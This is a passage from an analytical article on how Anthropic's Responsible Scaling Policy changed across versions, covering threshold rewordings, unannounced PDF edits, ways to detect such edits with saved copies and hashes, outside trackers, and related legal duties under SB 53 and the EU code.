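Anthropic's finding is compatible with its judgment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, because part of the threshold concerns the pace of progress across models. The finding relied on future models, so it depended largely on the words "or expect" in "observe or expect". It would have needed a different basis if the wording had required an observed doubling. Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But outsiders cannot check forecasts they haven't seen, and METR's list of material it could not share includes forecasts for future models.

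The finding also counts against the harshest reading of the July revision, that Anthropic made the test harder simply to avoid meeting it. If that were so, Anthropic would have had little reason to declare the harder test met four months later. The revision could still have delayed that declaration.

In version 3.1, Anthropic defined a "highly capable" model as one it concludes has crossed the research threshold, and version 3.4 still links the two. Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay development depend on that label, but a finding based on the company's pace and on expected models does not show which model, if any, now qualifies.

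By 13 November, Anthropic had not mentioned the finding on its updates page. This did not break its promise to log changes, because the policy's text had not changed. But in February it had announced on the same page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold. Anyone who relied on the page in November would have missed the positive result, so a checker should also follow system cards and securities filings.

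### Version 3.3 and the missing direction

Anthropic wrote in both records that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Neither entry shows whether the revision raised or lowered the threshold, but readers can find out by comparing versions 3.1 and 3.4, since Anthropic listed no other change to this threshold between them.

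| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can do | "significantly help" threat actors make or obtain and use such weapons | "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How much harm is possible | "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |

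The new text raises the capability a model must provide to qualify and lowers the harm the resulting weapon must be able to cause. The team must be able to go from design to deployment without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so a model that helps a great deal but leaves the team needing that specialist does not qualify. A model that replaces the specialist can now qualify even if the weapon would be no worse than COVID-19.

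In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the new wording narrows the threshold. He accepted expert substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one.

Mowshowitz also objected to changing thresholds in response to pending events. He expected AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He thought they should honour it even then, because such commitments are meant to settle the response before anyone has a reason to rationalise. He would still allow a company to loosen a rule on good evidence, since a company that could never loosen its rules would never write strict ones. But he thought the bar for doing so should be much higher, and that companies should be willing to make some real sacrifices first.

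Anthropic also listed "minor terminology changes" in version 3.3, and here the label seems fair. Anthropic renamed the category "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", probably in this revision, but kept its definition the same.

### Other changes in version 3.4

Anthropic can write a summary that shows the direction of a change. In its note on version 3.4, Anthropic wrote that it would share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and no longer with all staff who have regular clearance, so a reader can see who lost access. In the PDF, Anthropic added that the wider group would still receive minimally redacted copies, and cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change.

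The loss is larger than it looks, because staff access was part of the check on redactions. In version 3.1, Anthropic noted that many employees would see the unredacted report and could object if the public version was misleading. The new minimum is a fixed number, so its share of the staff will shrink if the company keeps growing.

Another item lets a Risk Report have a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used the full 30 days in August, when it published a report with a cut-off of 15 July. It said the change was meant to avoid rushed analysis, but a report can also leave out up to a month of new models and incidents.

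Anthropic described the last item as a clarification. It lets different outside reviewers examine different unredacted sections, provided that together they cover the whole report. Version 3.1 required a full review by at least one external reviewer whenever review was mandatory, but the new text doesn't require any single reviewer to see the whole report.

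## Looking for edits that no record mentions

The changes described so far all came with a new version number. A reader who sees that version 2.2 has replaced version 2.1 knows the text has changed and can compare the two. But Anthropic could also replace a PDF without changing the version number, and then few people would know to compare the old and new files.

Critics use words like "quiet" and "unannounced" for this, but also for two milder things:

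| Type of change | What it means | Cases in the RSP record |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded edit | The text changes without a new version number or a note | Two slightly different files of version 2.1, with no known change to a commitment |
| Unpublicised change | The company logs the change, but only where few people look | The withdrawn promise on ASL-4 evaluations, logged in the 2.1 PDF but not on the updates page |
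| Incomplete summary | The company announces a new version but leaves part of the change out of its summary | The financial promise dropped in version 2.0, and the general duty to pause dropped in version 3.0 |

By the time *Obsolete*'s article appeared, its word "quietly" described an unpublicised change. The dispute over version 2.2 fits none of the three, because Anthropic announced that change and critics disputed how small it was.

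An unrecorded edit to a commitment would plainly break the RSP's rule that Anthropic must record differences between versions.

OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP. When it published a new version in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the list of changes didn't mention that OpenAI had dropped its commitment to run safety tests on fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose). This would be an incomplete summary rather than an unrecorded edit, since OpenAI had announced the new version and readers could compare it with the old one.

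### How to test for an unrecorded edit

The test requires a copy made before the edit. When a version comes out, a checker should save the PDF, the updates page and any announcement, with the date and address of each. It also helps to compute a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. Two files with different hashes are not identical, but their wording may be, because exporting the same text to PDF again can change the hash. A checker who finds a mismatch still has to compare the words to see what, if anything, was edited.

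It is best to repeat the check from the link on the updates page rather than from the saved address. Anthropic may have put a new file at a new address and left the old one online, in which case the saved address would still return the old text.

Anthropic's redlines cannot replace this test. If the company edited version 2.1 and then made the redline for version 2.2 from the edited text, the redline would not show the earlier edit, but a diff against the checker's own copy would.

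The same method works for the updates page. The July and November 2026 copies match, but comparing them can't show edits made before July, when the note on version 2.1 was already more than a year old. Public web archives can sometimes fill such gaps if they captured the page at the right time.

### Comparing PDFs of version 2

Anthropic stores several PDFs of the second version of its policy at different addresses. Two are easy to confuse because they share a title, a layout and most of their text. One is marked as version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025. The other doesn't give its version number on the cover or inside, but its effective date, 15 October 2024, identifies it as version 2.0. A critic who took them for two copies of the same version would mistake the changes between versions 2.0 and 2.1 for unrecorded edits.

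The comparison does turn up changes that are missing from the 2.1 changelog or hard to see in it:

- In version 2.0, Anthropic would judge whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher "as assessed by performance on representative tasks". Version 2.1 drops those words.
- In version 2.0, Anthropic expected that automated research would require security against state-level thieves, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. In version 2.1, Anthropic requires only ASL-3 security for a model that can replace an entry-level researcher. It also turned an expected written case about the risk of misaligned goals into a firm requirement for such a model.
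- In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to specify the safeguards for automated research in more detail once a model could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Version 2.1 replaces this with a promise that covers every threshold, to describe the safeguards "as soon as feasible" and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reaches the threshold.
- In the steps for approving safeguards, "Capability Report" became "Safeguards Report", which corrects an obvious slip.

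Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it had "provided additional detail on the corresponding Required Safeguards". That is true but incomplete, because it leaves out that the company now expected less security for one threshold and had set a later final deadline for some of the details. The missing words about representative tasks became more interesting in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote that ruling out this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

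A machine comparison of these two files can also produce a false alarm. In its estimate of AI progress, Anthropic squares a growth factor of 35. Text copied from version 2.0 shows this as "35^2", but text copied from version 2.1 loses the superscript and shows "352". A diff would mark the number as changed, although the calculation is the same.

A third PDF allows a proper test because it has the same version number, 2.1, and effective date, 31 March 2025, as another file. The two differ in small ways. One file's table of contents still has the page numbers from version 2.0, ten of which are wrong. The other file, probably the later one, has the correct numbers and lacks a stray link to a Google Docs document. The policy's wording appears the same in a side-by-side reading, though a machine diff would be a stricter check.

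The corrected file's table of contents no longer lists the changelog, although the changelog is still at the end of the document. This looks like an accident, but it makes the admission about ASL-4 evaluations slightly harder to find.

Anthropic has issued two different files under one version number, and neither the updates page nor the changelog mentions the second. There is no documented case in which it changed a commitment this way.

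### What trackers capture

Outside trackers can provide dated copies that a checker did not save. ConductAtlas, an automated service that archives companies' policies, captured Anthropic's RSP material on 21 October 2026. It recorded the time to the minute, stored a snapshot, and computed one hash for the archived file and another for the text extracted from it. If both hashes change between captures, someone may have changed the words, but if only the file's hash changes, the edit is probably in the page's code or layout.

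The summary ConductAtlas attaches to the snapshot is much less reliable. A model generated it, and ConductAtlas labels it "not read by a person". The accompanying analysis lists state weapons programs and AI R&D-4 among the thresholds that trigger mandatory obligations, although Anthropic had replaced both by then. It also calls multi-party authorisation for access to model weights one of the policy's governance mechanisms, but the updates page includes that measure in Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024.

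These errors suggest that ConductAtlas captured the updates page and treated its old and new notes as one current policy. It dates the document 14 August 2026, which is the date of the page's note on the Risk Report, but no version of the RSP took effect that day. If ConductAtlas did capture the updates page, its hashes would change when a note was rewritten but might not change when a PDF was replaced behind the same link. Scheduled captures also miss any edit that a company makes and reverses between captures. ConductAtlas does keep a correction log and has withdrawn some of the clauses it published from this document. Its snapshots are useful evidence, but a checker should read the captured text and ignore the summary.

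The Midas Project posts its findings on X, explaining what a company has removed and why that might matter. These posts are easier to use than a pair of hashes, but they aren't a full archive, so a checker still needs copies of the page from before and after the change. The group also watches more than formal safety policies, as a case from March 2025 shows.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Anthropic and several other AI companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments proposed by the Biden administration. The commitments included testing systems before release, investing in cybersecurity and developing watermarks for AI-generated content. Anthropic listed its commitments on a web page called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", which it later renamed the Transparency Hub.

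In March 2025, The Midas Project noticed that some of Anthropic's commitments had disappeared from a page on its website. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the missing commitments included promises to share information across the industry on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images were still there.

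Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the same thread that "this isn't a change in substance". He wrote that it had caused confusion, that the company was working on a fix, and that it still followed the White House commitments. People of Color in Tech took this to mean that the removal was unintentional. Clark did not say so in the words quoted, and a company can deliberately reorganise a page without meaning to drop a promise.

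The unrecorded edit was to Anthropic's website, not to the RSP. The policy supports Clark on the narrower point. In version 2.1, which took effect later that month, Anthropic still wrote that the RSP helped satisfy "our Voluntary White House Commitments (2023)". The company had replaced version 2.0's link to the live White House site with one to an archive of the Biden administration's pages, so someone had evidently looked at the reference and kept it.

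Version 3.4 of the RSP no longer mentions the White House commitments. In the risk assessment section of the Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) now links its practices to other voluntary agreements, including the G7's code of conduct and the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. To find out whether Anthropic still considers itself bound by a particular promise, a checker may therefore have to follow it across several documents.

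### Goals that change outside the policy

Since version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic has kept some of its plans in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can change without issuing a new version of the RSP. The RSP does not require board approval for these changes. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's contents as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

Version 3.4 of the policy contains some protection against quiet retreats. Anthropic promises to keep past Roadmaps online and to report whether it achieved its goals. Each Risk Report must also cover changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals. Anthropic also promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it, which is weaker than a ban. Since Anthropic publishes the Roadmap in redacted form, outsiders may not see every goal in full.

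The record of these changes is split between two pages. In April 2026, Anthropic announced on the RSP updates page that it had met two goals. It had launched its "moonshot" research projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects now under way. It had also completed an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. When it completed the red-teaming goal in October, it recorded this in the separate archive of former goals but not on the updates page.

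A change to the Roadmap can also make the RSP out of date, because the policy's column of Anthropic's own plans draws partly on other documents. In version 3.4, that column still lists a plan to make internal red-teamers better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programs. This appears to be the goal that Anthropic marked as complete in October. A diff of the RSP would show no change, so a checker should also save the Roadmap and its archive of former goals.

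### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The RSP's own rule covers more than material changes and requires Anthropic to share a new version by the day it takes effect, but the RSP doesn't require Anthropic to give reasons.

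Anthropic has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code is closer to what a checker would want, because signatories that update their safety framework must include a changelog explaining how and why it changed, with a version number and a date. However, the code is mainly designed to inform the EU's AI Office. It calls for public summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, so outsiders may never see the full changelog.

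Anthropic treats a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, as the one these duties cover. It published the framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes the framework as its compliance framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements" and calls the RSP its voluntary policy. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the RSP, but acknowledges that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". A regulator could disagree about which document counts, since both concern catastrophic risks.

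The two documents also cover different risks. According to the Hub, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The RSP has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework does not list automated research, so on Anthropic's reading the company could probably revise that threshold again without being legally required to justify the change.
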